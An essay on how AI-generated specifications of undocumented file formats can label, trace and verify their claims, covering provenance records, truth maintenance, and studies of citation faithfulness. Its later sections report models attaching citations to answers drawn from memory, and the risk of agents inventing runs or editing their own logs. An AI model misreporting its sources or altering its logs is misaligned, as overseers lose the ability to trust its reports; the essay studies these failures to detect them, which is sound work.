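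The tags can record more than the brackets can. TEI's *att.editLike* has one attribute for the kind of evidence (internal, external or the scholar's own conjecture) and separate attributes for how certain the restoration is and who is responsible for it. EpiDoc's *Parallel Text* provides the value "parallel" for missing words that an editor takes from another copy of the same decree. Plain brackets would not distinguish those words from a guess.

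An editor can also record which part of an interpretation is doubtful. TEI's *Certainty, Precision, and Responsibility* separates doubt about where a tag belongs from doubt about whether it is the right tag or whether its content is correct. A file format specification needs similar distinctions, because someone may be sure that bytes 14–15 are zero but unsure whether they form one field or two.

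A specification should mark the exact words that someone supplied, as the editors do. A reader can cross out the bracketed letters in "[In]comparabilis" to see what is on the stone. Likewise, a reader can cross out everything labelled inferred or recalled in the header to see what is in the files. A note on the first page that "some fields are inferred" doesn't identify which ones.

The Gene Ontology, a shared database of what genes do, uses a similar system. Each entry links a gene to a function, cites a reference and carries an evidence code, which shows whether the support is, for instance, an experiment, a comparison with related genes or an author's statement in a paper. The database's *Guide to GO Evidence Codes* says the codes "cannot be used as a measure of the quality" of an entry, because methods of the same kind can differ in reliability and people can apply a good method badly.

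Under the same rule, the label records what kind of support a claim has, not how good that support is. An agent that read bytes 8–9 in the wrong order would get 512 instead of 2 and label the wrong number as observed. The inferred claim about the length is safer than that observation.

When a paper gives two kinds of evidence for the same function, the biologists who maintain the database can make two entries with different codes. The writer of a specification can do the same. If a manual for the weather station turns up and describes bytes 4–7 as the length, the writer can add a documented entry and keep the inferred one, so that the reader sees both kinds of support.

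The database also accepts weak entries as long as they carry the right code. A later edition, Gene Ontology's *Guide to GO evidence codes*, says that nobody reviews the automatically generated entries one by one and that readers generally can't trace them to an experiment. Users can filter entries by their evidence, according to Alliance of Genome Resources' *Evidence codes*. Recalled claims could stay in a specification if they were labelled too. Someone searching old manuals could then use the suggestion that bytes 8–9 are a version number as a lead, and someone writing a converter could filter it out.

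*Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence better known as ICD 203, requires intelligence analysts to separate the information they have from their assumptions and conclusions. They should state any assumption that an argument depends on or that bridges an important gap, and explain what follows if it is wrong. Where appropriate, they should also name indicators that would change their judgment.

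The last of these is the rule to borrow, and it is why the header's records have a "would_change" entry. An analyst might write that troops leaving a border would change the forecast of an invasion. For the header, a file containing two recordings could change the claim about the length. Writing this down in advance makes it harder to explain the evidence away later, which the agents in Nishizaka and colleagues' puzzles tended to do.

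### Leaving a question open in Spec Kit

The unknown label is useful only if the writer is free to leave questions unanswered. In Spec Kit, GitHub's toolkit for having agents write a specification before code, the agent marks an open question by writing NEEDS CLARIFICATION in square brackets, followed by the question. An example on Mintlify, a documentation site, is a requirement for signing users in. The request didn't mention a method, so the agent asks whether users should sign in by email and password, through another service, or either way.

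The instructions for using the marker have become more restrictive. notex.nvim's *Feature Specification*, an October 2025 copy of an early template, required the agent to mark each unclear aspect of the request. SkillsMP's *speckit-specify*, which reproduces the instructions as of June 2026, limits the agent to three markers. If there are more, the agent must keep the three most critical and "make informed guesses for the rest". A checklist also requires that no markers remain when planning begins.

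The finished specification has a section for assumptions, so some of the guesses stay visible. Users can also run a separate step that prompts them to clarify anything underspecified and adds their answers to the specification. GitHub's *Quick Start Guide* includes this step in the full process but leaves it out of the shorter path for small features.

A limit like this makes sense for new software. If the user hasn't said how long to keep old records, the agent can propose a common period, and if the user accepts it, the program will work that way. In a reconstruction, the system already exists, so the guess may be false. The weather-station header has six claims that are inferred, recalled or unknown. With only three markers, the other three would become plain statements or entries in a list of assumptions away from the fields they concern. Requiring every marker to be cleared is worse,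 because it may be impossible to find out what bytes 14–15 were for.

A finished specification for a reconstruction should therefore be allowed to contain any number of unknowns. An experiment by Macke and Doyle, which Macedo and Costa cite, also supports leaving them in. Incorrect documentation made language models worse at understanding code, while missing or incomplete documentation didn't necessarily do the same kind of harm.

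### Words or percentages

The intelligence directive gives likelihood words fixed meanings on a seven-step scale, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%), with "likely" meaning 55–80%. This stops two analysts from using the same word for very different odds. It also makes their forecasts easier to check, since it is usually clear whether an event such as an invasion happened by a given date. Claims about a lost file format may never be settled. If an agent wrote that bytes 8–9 were 90% likely to be a version number, no one could tell where the 90% came from.

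It is better to give a count where there is one, because a count such as 400 files out of 400 can support a calculation. Suppose a share *p* of all the station's files have something other than 2 in bytes 8–9. The chance that 400 files drawn at random include none of these is (1 − *p*)^400, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.75%. If the surviving files were a random sample, we could be fairly confident that fewer than one in a hundred of the station's files was different.

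Surviving files are rarely a random sample, though. If all 400 came from one weather station, they are weak evidence about files from other stations. The calculation also doesn't establish what the 2 means, since it could be just as common if it were a count of sensors.

A specification could also give the writer's confidence in each claim, but intelligence agencies have found this difficult. Their directive lets analysts report both how likely an event is and how confident they are in that judgment, but not in the same sentence. A review by National Intelligence University (2024) found that the directive didn't define the levels of confidence, agencies used different criteria, most reports seemed to settle on "moderate", and readers confused confidence with likelihood. In the 1970s, the Defense Intelligence Agency tried using percentages for how likely a judgment was to be valid and letters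 for confidence in the sources, but it dropped the experiment. One analyst thought part of the trouble came from trying to "communicate on one scale concepts that require at least two scales".

The two scales are hard to keep apart because they depend on much the same evidence. The university's paper gives the nonsensical example of an analyst who is almost certain that one country will invade another but has low confidence in that judgment. Status labels largely avoid the problem because they describe things people can look up, such as whether a test is on record, rather than a level of confidence, which people can disagree about. A writer who also wants to show how strong an inference is can use an ordinary word such as "probably" and give the reason beside it.

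### How many labels, and what they cost

Choosing the number of labels means trading detail against ease of use. The Gene Ontology has more than twenty codes and a decision tree for choosing between them, which suits specialists who do this work every day. Reversa's three classes are easier to learn but miss some useful distinctions. A separate label is worth having when it would change what the reader does. Under Reversa's definitions, the date and the version number in the weather-station header could both count as inferred, but a reader who doubts the date can check the reasoning for mistakes, while one who doubts the version number has no reasoning to check and needs to find a source.

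Labelling every claim takes time. Even the cash-machine program, a small teaching project, produced 517 claims. At two minutes each, checking them would take a person about 17 hours. The records also need upkeep, because a link from a claim to a line of code can break when the code changes. Macedo and Costa accept this extra work and recommend measuring it, since a useful specification may still be impractical for a real team if it takes too much effort to maintain.

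Some claims need more effort than others. The writer can use one line above a table to label all its values as observed in the 400 files, then mark only the exceptions. A script can recheck those values, so people can focus on the inferred and recalled claims. How much those claims matter depends on how the specification will be used. A developer whose program only displays old weather recordings may never need to know what bytes 8–9 mean. But a program that writes new files for another station has to put something in those bytes, and if the 2 is a count of sensors, a wrong guess could make the files unreadable.

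The writer also has to decide how readers should treat an unlabelled claim. In the Leiden conventions, unmarked text is text that the editor could read clearly. This works because trained editors habitually mark what they add. Under the same rule, if an agent forgot to label a guess, readers would mistake it for an observation. It is safer to treat every unlabelled claim as recalled until someone finds its support, even though some well-supported claims will then look weaker than they are.

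## Recording where each claim came from and withdrawing it when its support fails

A status label describes a claim's support at the time of writing, and that support can fail later. Suppose an archivist learns that a volunteer once ran a repair script on 60 of the 400 weather-station files, so those 60 aren't original recordings. Some claims about the header may be wrong as a result, while others don't depend on those files. If nobody recorded which files each claim came from, the archivist has to either recheck every claim or keep them all.

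*Provenance* is the record of which sources, steps and agents a claim came from. It lets someone else repeat the work behind a claim and find every other claim that relied on the same file, tool or guess.

### What the record contains

The weather-station records so far give each claim's source and the claims it rests on. A full provenance record also identifies the exact files, the tool run, the model and the date. Suppose a logbook turns up in the same box as the files, with one handwritten time for each recording. When the agent reads bytes 10–13 as seconds, the gaps between recordings match the gaps in the logbook. The agent now has a second reason to think that the bytes count seconds, and it records the claim like this:

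```json
{
  "id": "H13",
  "claim": "Bytes 10-13 count seconds.",
  "status": "inferred",
  "artifacts": "files 001-400 and logbook scan; SHA-256 hashes in hashes.txt",
  "location": "offset 10, 4 bytes, lowest byte first",
  "tool_run": "run 31, compare_gaps.py version 3, output in run31.txt",
  "made_by": "model name and version; prompt and answer in run31.log",
  "date": "2026-11-14",
  "rests_on": [["H7", "A1"], ["H12", "A2"]]
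}
```

A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing a single byte changes the hash. If the original recordings turn up, comparing hashes will show which of the 400 files the volunteer altered. For a compiled program, the location would be an address, and for source code it would be a file and a line number. Both can shift whenever the program changes, so they are of little use without the hash of the version the agent examined.

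Tools have faults, so the record should include the tool's version. If a new release of a decompiler fixes a mistake in how it reads negative numbers, someone can then look up the claims that came from the old release. Rerunning a script should reproduce its output, but rerunning a model may not, so the record should also include the model's answer.

Each inner list under "rests_on" is one complete line of support. H7 is the observation that the bytes, read as seconds from the start of 1970, give dates between 2009 and 2011. It supports the claim only together with assumption A1, that the count starts in 1970. H12 is the observation that the gaps match the logbook, and A2 is the assumption that the logbook belongs to this station.

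### PROV and PROV-AGENT

The World Wide Web Consortium published PROV, a general model for such records, in 2013. It has three basic classes. An *entity* is a piece of data, an *activity* is a process, and an *agent* is a person or program responsible for an activity. In the weather-station example, the files and the logbook scan are entities, run 31 is an activity that used them and generated a table of gaps, and the AI model is an agent. The links between them have standard names, such as "used" and "wasGeneratedBy", so a program can follow them from a result back to the original files.

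*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extended the provenance model to AI agents by adding entries for prompts, responses, model settings, individual model calls and the tools an agent runs. Much of the recording is automatic. Once a programmer adds one line above a tool's code, the system stores the tool's inputs and outputs each time it runs. The first version stores only an ID and a name for the agent itself, but the design has room for version details, which a reconstruction would need.

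The demonstration imitates a workflow for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors measure each printed layer, a physics model predicts the results of different settings, and an agent using GPT-4o chooses among the settings. Each choice feeds into the next one. When a choice looks wrong, a user can follow the links back to the prompt, the response and the sensor readings, or forward to the later results. Souza and colleagues show that these searches are possible, but don't report how much overhead the recording adds or whether it helps people find errors faster.

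The forward search also returns too much. Every choice uses the one before it, so a mistake at layer 2 puts all later layers on the list, and a print can have thousands of layers. The agent might have made many of those later choices even without the mistake.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between what influenced a result and what supports it. A false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without being evidence for anything. If content flowed from a source into a claim but nobody has recorded whether the source supports the claim, the paper calls the link a "candidate". An automatic log of a reconstruction consists mostly of candidate links. It can show that the agent opened the logbook before it wrote about seconds, but not whether the logbook supports what the agent wrote.

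Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on the subject and found that few reported logs that reveal later tampering. An agent that can edit files may be able to edit its own log, so the log is safer stored where the agent can't write.

### Withdrawing a claim step by step

Once the support links exist, a program can work out which claims to withdraw. Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) describes a way to do this. His program stores each belief with its justifications, which are lists of other beliefs. A belief is "in" if everything on at least one of its lists is in, and "out" otherwise.

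Suppose the agent adds a claim, H14, that recordings 212 and 213 began an hour apart. It needs the claim about seconds and a further assumption, A3, that the number marks the start of a recording. The archivist then finds a reason to doubt that the count starts in 1970. The program would proceed as follows:

1. It marks A1 as out.
2. It looks for claims that list A1 and finds the one about seconds.
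3. It checks whether that claim has another complete line of support. The logbook provides one, so the claim stays in.
4. It leaves the claim about the hour alone, because everything that claim needs is still in.

Without the logbook, the claim about seconds would become "out" at step 3, and then so would the claim about the hour. "Out" means a claim has lost its support, though it may still be true. The program keeps the old justifications, so if the archivist's doubt is mistaken, both claims can be restored without anyone repeating the reasoning.

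Doyle's justifications can also list beliefs that must be out, which is useful for working assumptions such as "each file contains one recording, unless someone has found a file with two". If someone finds such a file, the assumption automatically goes out.

Claims can end up supporting each other in a circle. Suppose an agent copies a guess from the specification into a comment in the new program, and another agent later cites that comment as evidence for the specification. Each statement now appears to have a source. Doyle's method requires a chain of support that starts outside the circle, so neither statement is enough to justify keeping the other.

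When two beliefs contradict each other, Doyle's program traces both back to the assumptions behind them and drops one of those assumptions. For a lost file format, a person should probably choose which one to drop, because the program can find the assumptions involved but may have no good grounds for deciding which is false.

The system holds only one consistent set of beliefs at a time, which is awkward for someone who wants to compare a count from 1970 with a count from 2000. Johan de Kleer removed this restriction in *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986). In his version, each claim carries all the smallest sets of assumptions under which it holds. If we take the agent's observations as given, the sets are:

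- Bytes 10–13 count seconds: {A1} or {A2}
- Recordings 212 and 213 began an hour apart: {A1, A3} or {A2, A3}

To get the second line, the program adds A3 to each set for the claim about seconds. It then discards any set that contains a smaller one, since the extra assumptions aren't needed, and any set that contradicts itself, such as one in which the count starts in both 1970 and 2000.

Dropping an assumption means deleting every set that contains it. Without A1, {A2, A3} still supports the claim about the hour. Without A3, that claim has no sets left and must be withdrawn, but the claim about seconds is unaffected.

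The drawback is that the number of sets can grow very quickly. Twenty assumptions have more than a million possible combinations. Most of these combinations never matter. A file header may involve only a few assumptions, but a large business system could have hundreds.

### Joint and alternative support

Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen found a compact way to write the same information for databases in *Provenance Semirings* (2007). Each row of data gets a symbol, and each result of a query gets an expression built from those symbols. Multiplication means that the result needed both pieces of data, and addition means that either was enough. Applied to the weather station, with the observations again taken as given, this yields:

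seconds = A1 + A2

hour apart = (A1 + A2) × A3 = A1·A3 + A2·A3

The same expression can answer several questions, depending on the values we put in and how we define the two operations. For the claim about the hour:

| Question | Values | × means | + means | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it survive if A1 fails? | A1 = 0, A2 = A3 = 1 | Both must be 1 | Either can be 1 | Yes |
| Does it survive if A3 fails? | A3 = 0, A1 = A2 = 1 | Both must be 1 | Either can be 1 | No |
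| How strong is its support? | A1 moderate, A2 strong, A3 weak | Take the weaker | Take the stronger | Weak |
| How many lines of support does it have? | 1 for each | Multiply | Add | 2 |

Joint support, where a claim needs every part to hold, is at best as strong as its weakest part. It is often weaker, because each extra assumption could also be wrong. If three independent assumptions each have a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is only about 73%. With alternative support, a claim can still be supported by the remaining lines if one fails.

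In the last answer in the table, the claim about the hour has two lines of support, but both need A3, so they aren't independent. Suppose again that each assumption has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others. Each line then has an 81% chance of holding (0.9 × 0.9). The factored expression gives an 89% chance that at least one line holds, because there is a 99% chance that A1 or A2 is true and a 90% chance that A3 is (0.99 × 0.9). Treating the lines as independent, which is an easy mistake, would give 96% (1 − 0.19²). The second line therefore adds about 8 percentage points instead of 15.

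These invented percentages only illustrate the arithmetic, and an agent rarely has a basis for real ones. Even without percentages, the expression shows that testing A3 would help more than another logbook.

### The unmapped region in a World of Warships file

A real format description shows how a guess can remain after its support has failed. landaire's *WoWs Toolkit* is a set of tools for reading replays, ship models and other files from the online game World of Warships. One of its components comes with format descriptions, including *WoWs .geometry File Format*, hosted on Docs.rs, which covers files that store the 3D shapes of ships. The version of 18 February 2026 gives the layout of an example file for a ship called Colossus. Of the file's 192,311 bytes, 187,424 (97%) are in an "unmapped region" that "likely contains additional mesh data".

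A day later, *wowsunpack 0.21.0* added a long section about armor. According to that section, armor data begins 32 bytes after the start of the structure that describes the armor model. In the Colossus layout, that structure starts at byte 4,804 (0x012C4 in hexadecimal), so the armor data should start at byte 4,836 (0x012E4), which is exactly where the unmapped region starts. Under the section's rule for where armor data ends, the data in this file ends 32 bytes after the region does.

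| Bytes | Layout of 18 February | Layout under the armor rules of 19 February |
|---|---|---|
| 4,804–4,835 | Description of the armor model | Description of the armor model |
| 4,836–192,259 | Unmapped, likely other mesh data | Armor data |
| 192,260–192,291 | Armor data | The last 32 bytes of the armor data |
| 192,292–192,310 | Name of the armor model | Name of the armor model |

Nobody withdrew the guess when the new section was added, and *wowsunpack 0.22.0* still contained both on 25 February. The release list for *wowsunpack 0.43.0* (2026) shows 20 more versions by 27 June, so someone may have corrected the description since.

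The conflict is clear from the description alone, but deciding which statement is right takes more evidence. The region is 187,424 bytes long, or 11,714 × 16, which fits the armor section's description of data made up of 16-byte entries. This is weak support, because one in sixteen arbitrary lengths would be divisible by 16, and many other kinds of graphics data also come in 16-byte blocks.

The project's own program provides better support. The code in *wowsunpack 0.31.0*, from April, reads armor data by the later rules. According to a comment in the code, the structure's pointer marks the start of the data for collision models but points near the end for armor models. This probably explains the original mistake. Whoever wrote the layout seems to have assumed that the pointer worked the same way for both, found only 32 bytes of armor data at that position, and had 187,424 bytes left over.

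Running the program on the Colossus file would properly test the claim that the region holds armor data. Each group of armor data starts with a count of the points that follow, and the program stops with an error if a count is larger than the number of entries left. If the region held something else, the program would very likely run into such a count. Until someone reports such a run, the claim is inferred.

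The assumption about the pointer supports at least four statements in the description: that the armor data is 32 bytes long, that the large region is unmapped, that this region likely holds other mesh data, and that the structure's size field gives the total size of the armor data. If the author had listed the assumption under each statement, a script could have flagged all four as soon as the new section contradicted it. Hedging the third statement with "likely" was reasonable, but it didn't help anyone find that statement again.

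The old layout could still mislead a developer who passes only the 32 bytes labelled as armor data to the April version's armor reader. Those bytes make up exactly two entries, and the code skips the first two entries as a header. It therefore returns an armor model with no triangles and gives no error message.

The description also omits the version of the game and the person or model that wrote each part, though it identifies the source program file and the analysis tool, Binary Ninja. It lists dozens of function addresses, which can change with every new build. According to the description, a table of 255 armor materials "was completely restructured" after an earlier version of the game. Material 32 in that table is the side of a turret, but a reader with a different version can't tell whether 32 still means that.

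Missing provenance also makes it hard to tell whether a matching outside source is independent confirmation. A second project's *wows_geometry_header Struct Reference* lists the same twelve header fields in the same order. The match is alternative support for the header only if neither project copied from the other. Many of the names are nearly the same, such as "mergedVerticesPtr" and "off_merged_vertices". That could be due to copying, but both projects could also have taken the names from the game.

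### Keeping facts apart from explanations

In a business system, the links between pieces of evidence differ in kind as well as in strength. For example, the billing program stops applying a discount above 500 orders. Source code analysis shows that the billing routine calls a discount function, and a configuration file contains the number 500. A similarity search finds a test with "bulk customer" in its name. A model then reads all three and writes that the company excludes its largest customers from discounts.

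*Intelligent Methods for Software Architecture and Business Logic Recovery*, a 2026 review by Tsurkan and Ponepaliak, says such links should keep their type, source and level of confidence. The call to the discount function is a structural fact that anyone can check in the code. The similarity between the test and the billing routine is only a lead, because two pieces of code can share vocabulary and implement different rules. The model's sentence is a hypothesis until someone compares it with other evidence. If a diagram shows all three links as identical lines, the business rule will look well established even though its central claim is a guess.

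Provenance expressions show why the model's sentence shouldn't count as another line of support. The model wrote it from the call, the number and the test, so adding it would count the same evidence twice. Tsurkan and Ponepaliak recommend storing each explanation with the artifacts in the prompt, the passages that support it and the unverified assumptions. An automatic log can list the artifacts, but identifying the supporting passages and unverified assumptions takes judgment.

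The review also rates five groups of methods from 0 to 3 on several criteria. Traditional code analysis gets 3 for making the status of its evidence clear but 1 for explaining what the code means to the business. Language models get 1 for evidence and 3 for business meaning. A combined system that keeps the types of links separate gets 3 on everything. Those top scores are a goal rather than a result, because Tsurkan and Ponepaliak describe the system as a research task and the scores as their own judgments.

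### Whether the records are worth the cost

One objection to keeping these records is that most will never be used, because most claims will never need to be withdrawn. On a project with a deadline, people could use that time to check the claims instead.

At roughly half a minute each, recording the support for the 517 claims about the cash machine would take a little over four hours. If a source then turned out to be bad and 30 claims depended on it, rechecking those 30 at roughly two minutes each would take an hour, compared with 17 hours for the full set. The first time this happened, the records would save more time than they took to make. They would save nothing if no source ever failed, or if a failure affected nearly every claim, for instance because the agent had analysed the wrong version of the program.

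The calculation assumes that, without records, someone would recheck all 517 claims. More likely, nobody would, and the wrong ones would stay in the specification. Later readers would then have to deal with the errors, and the project's budget doesn't account for that.

There is little evidence from real projects. *Leveraging Generative AI for Extracting Business Requirements from Legacy COBOL and PL/I* (2026) describes a system that links each extracted business rule to the code behind it. For 3.4 million lines from a financial company, the paper puts the work at about 3,300 hours with the system and 10,900 by hand, so the links didn't cancel out the time saved. The system made 5,950 errors, about 8% more than the 5,492 in the manual analysis. It wasn't compared with a version without links, so the figures don't show how much work the links added or how many errors they helped people catch.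 The paper warns that traceability "alone cannot ensure correctness".

The objection applies most strongly to keeping detailed records for every claim. A tool can log files, versions and outputs automatically with little overhead, as PROV-AGENT does, and the writer can reserve careful work for assumptions that support many claims. Byte order, the meaning of a pointer and the program's version are good candidates, and a script can count how many claims depend on each.

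If a claim depends on an assumption that nobody wrote down, dependency tracking can't withdraw the claim when the assumption turns out to be false. The World of Warships layout may have gone wrong this way, since an author who takes for granted that two pointers work alike has no reason to record it. Asking the agent what else would have to be true for a claim to hold may reveal some of these assumptions, but others will surface only when a prediction fails.

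## Checking that a cited source supports the claim and was used

The record for the claim that bytes 10–13 count seconds lists a logbook, a script and a run that compared the two. The agent wrote parts of that record itself. It could have cited a logbook page that doesn't exist, or one that has no times on it. It could have settled on seconds before opening the logbook and added the reference afterwards. It could have reported a comparison it never ran. Each of these faults needs a different check.

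| Check | What it catches | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Invented files, pages and line numbers | Seconds, with a script |
| The source supports the claim | Misread, irrelevant or overstretched sources | A few minutes of a person's time, or a less reliable automatic check |
| The model relied on the source | Claims from memory with a citation added afterwards | Several new runs for each claim |
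| The reported test ran | Invented runs, and results from another version | Seconds if the tool kept a log, otherwise a rerun |

Doing these checks in this order makes sense because a claim that cites a missing page needs no further checking until someone finds a real source.

### Sources that exist but don't support the claim

For a data file, a script can confirm that the hash matches and that the file is long enough to contain the cited position. Citations to source code can be as easy to look up. *Citation-Grounded Code Comprehension* (2025) describes a test in which every answer to a question about a Python project had to cite a file and a range of lines. However, 62.3% of the questions needed evidence from several files, so a single valid citation often couldn't support the whole answer.

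AI agents that research questions on the web are better at finding real sources than at representing them accurately. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) scored reports from 14 models on whether the links worked, whether the linked pages were relevant and whether those pages supported the claims. The models consistently gave working links to relevant pages, but every provider scored lowest on factual support. Factual support also got worse as the agents searched more, while the other scores held steady.

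How often the cited page supports the claim depends on the test. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On another benchmark, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested a much smaller agent and found that the sources supported 45% of its cited claims. Showing the agent more of the source text raised this to 58%. Starting from the correct sources gave the same 58%, so an agent with the right manual may still misreport it if it sees too little of the text.

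These agents cited web pages, so their error rates may not carry over to agents that cite files and programs. A script can check a number cited from a file more reliably than anyone can check a paraphrase of a web page. But the AI has to infer what the bytes in an undocumented file mean, whereas a web page usually explains its numbers.

Automatic metrics can check support in bulk, but their accuracy varies with the kind of text. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, compared eight metrics with human judgments. They measured how often each metric scored a supported claim above an unsupported one, so 0.5 is chance level. A metric that tests whether one text implies another scored 0.90 on a set of short claims but 0.53 on a set of long answers. A metric based on word similarity did best on the long answers, at 0.91, but scored 0.69 on the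 short claims. Choosing a metric for each dataset by its average score on the others worked worse than using the same metric throughout.

A language model asked to judge the citations avoided such collapses, but it cost about 100 times as much, didn't always perform best and could give different answers on different runs. Ding and colleagues recommend validating a metric on the data it will be applied to. For a reconstruction, a person could check 50 citations by hand and see whether the metric agrees before relying on it for the rest.

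### Sources that the model didn't use

A citation can lead to a real source that supports the claim and still be misleading about where the claim came from. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, studied this in systems that retrieve documents and give them to a model before it answers. They distinguish *citation correctness*, which means that the cited source supports the claim, from *citation faithfulness*. A citation is faithful if three conditions hold:

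- The document was among those the model received.
- The document supports the statement.
- The document causally affected the statement.

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Germany and gives it a document that names Berlin. The model could take the answer from the document, or it could generate the answer from what it learned in training and then look for a document that agrees. The sentence and citation would be the same either way. Wallat and colleagues call the second process *post-rationalization*.

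How the model reached a claim usually doesn't matter to a reader who opens the cited source and finds the exact statement there. It matters more when people check a sample of claims and trust the rest. An agent that fills in a specification from its memory of a similar format will be right wherever the two formats agree. A sample from those parts would pass every check for support but miss the errors, which would be where the formats differ.

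Wallat and colleagues tested Command-R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. They gave it real user questions from a collection called Natural Questions, each with five passages from Wikipedia. They then took a short phrase for which the model had cited one passage, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different document. When they asked the question again, they counted how often the model cited the altered document for that phrase:

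| Where they added the phrase | How often the model cited that document |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document that the model judged relevant but hadn't cited | 57% |
| A document that the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The phrase alone gave the model no new information about the question, yet it was often enough to get a document cited. This shows that Command-R+ placed some of its citations by matching words. The 57% is the share of altered documents that the model cited, counting only answers in which the phrase came up again. It is not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful, although the paper's abstract suggests it is.

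The experiment is also only indirect evidence that the model answered from memory. A model could take the answer from the right passage and then cite the wrong one because it contains the same words. The answer would still have come from the documents. To tell these cases apart, someone has to change the fact in the source and see whether the answer changes. Wallat and colleagues list this as another condition for a faithful citation, but they didn't test it.

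In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, allowing exactly one citation per sentence, and found a smaller effect. In one case the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in a Batman film and cited the article about him. When Khan and Bhuyan copied four words of its answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead, even though the article was still available.

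On Natural Questions, this happened in 14% of cases with relevant but uncited passages and in 11% with random ones. The 11% is close to the original 12%, but the 14% is far below 57%. The models and methods differ. Command-R+ could attach several citations to a phrase, so it could add the altered document without dropping the original. Khan and Bhuyan also counted answers in which the phrase didn't appear again.

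They added a control in which they planted nothing, which matters most for documents that the model had already cited for something else. When they counted a citation anywhere in the answer, the model cited these documents in 79–90% of cases. This rate is high because the test selects documents that the answer already cites, and without the added words it was 100%. When they counted only citations for the planted claim, the effect was 11–20 percentage points. They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. Two cited about as faithfully as the original, and the third slightly less so.

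van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B, another small model. They asked it questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other to find out which values made the model add a citation. A match between "Uganda" in the document and "Uganda" in the question had a strong influence. The model's internal state at the answer itself, "Kampala", was not among the most decisive parts.

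This suggests that the model decides whether to cite partly by matching names, in a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer. Van Dort and Heuss didn't trace how the model forms its answers, so they couldn't establish how much the two processes overlap. If larger agents work similarly, an agent that labels a field "speed" might cite a line of code because it contains that word, regardless of what the line does.

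### Changing a fact in the source

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly whether a model had used the passages. They replaced a value that appeared in both the answer and the passages, usually a date, with a false one everywhere in the passages and asked the question again. The model had used the passages if it gave the false value, and its memory if it repeated the original.

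Across six models, 1.2% to 15.7% of answers came from memory. In the Qwen2.5 family, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest. Four of the six models cited sources regularly, and they attached a citation to 89–100% of their answers from memory, about as often as to their other answers. All six models are small and old by current standards, so the rates for today's agents could be quite different.

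A standard support checker, which tests whether a passage implies a claim, did no better than chance at telling answers from memory apart from the others. Abbas and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable, because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That holds for ordinary passages but not for their altered ones, where the original value was gone and no citation could agree with an answer from memory. For one model, the cited passage contained the stated value in none of the 35 answers from memory, compared with 96.5% of the others. A plain text search would have caught what the checker missed, so when a claim contains a number, it is safer to have a script look for that number in the source.

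They also tried to detect when a model answered from memory, without changing the source. The best methods compared the model's word probabilities with and without the passages, but even these weren't accurate enough to act on. These methods mainly measured whether the model could give the fact from memory, and a model that could do so may still have taken it from the source.

### The altered-input test for a file format

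The same test works on a reconstruction. Suppose the weather station also has a microphone, and its sound files begin with the letters RIFF, as files in the common WAV format do. In a WAV file, bytes 22–23 give the number of audio channels. The agent writes that bytes 22–23 hold the number of channels, which is 2, and cites those bytes. They do hold a 2, but the agent could have written the same line without reading them, because it knows the WAV format and stereo sound is common.

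In the *altered-input test*, someone changes the artifact, gives the changed copy to the agent in a new session and sees whether the claim changes. Different alterations test different parts of the claim:

| Alteration | If the claim changes | If the claim stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Change the 2 to a 1 | The agent read the value | The value came from memory or from somewhere else in the file |
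| Hide the file name and change the letters RIFF | The agent relied on recognising the format | The agent has other support, or recognised the format in another way |
| Leave the header alone and replace the sound with a single channel | The agent compared the header with the sound | The agent took the meaning from memory |

An agent can pass the test for the value but fail the test for the meaning. That means it read the 2 but relied on memory for the claim that bytes in this position give the number of channels. The specification should record the value and the meaning as separate claims, and mark the value as observed and the meaning as recalled.

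The test can easily go wrong, and the citation studies show several ways to prevent this.

*The test should change every copy of the fact.* Abbas and colleagues at first changed the text of the passages but not the titles. The models could still find the original value in a title, which roughly doubled the measured rate of answers from memory. File formats often repeat information too. In a WAV file, the bytes per second and the bytes per sample frame both depend on the number of channels, so an agent could work out the original channel count of 2 from either one. Any checksum would also need updating, or the agent might treat the whole file as damaged.

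The new value should be believable. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by 2–5 years, Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory in 4.6% of cases, compared with 16.3% when they moved them by 120–200 years. A header with 900 channels would test whether the agent accepts an absurd number rather than whether it reads the file.

The tester should keep everything else the same. An agent may do worse on a completely new file simply because that file is harder. *MemoReason* (2026) avoids this by filling the same document templates with real and invented facts, so the structure and questions stay the same.

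It helps to include an unaltered copy, because an agent may describe a file differently on a second run even if nothing has changed. Running the agent several times on both the altered and unaltered copies shows how much of the difference is due to the alteration.

During the test, the agent shouldn't have access to the original file, its earlier notes or the web, because it could get the answer from any of them. The altered copies should stay separate from the real artifacts so that nobody later mistakes a copy for evidence.

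Some agents will detect the alteration. In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model reported the false value from the passage, gave the value from its memory and flagged the source as apparently wrong. In a reconstruction, that answer would be useful because it separates what the file contains from what the model supplied from memory.

A failed test doesn't prove that a claim is false. If the agent says "2" whatever the bytes contain, a script can read the original file and confirm the 2, and the claim about the value then counts as observed. A script can't confirm what the value means, so the claim about its meaning stays recalled.

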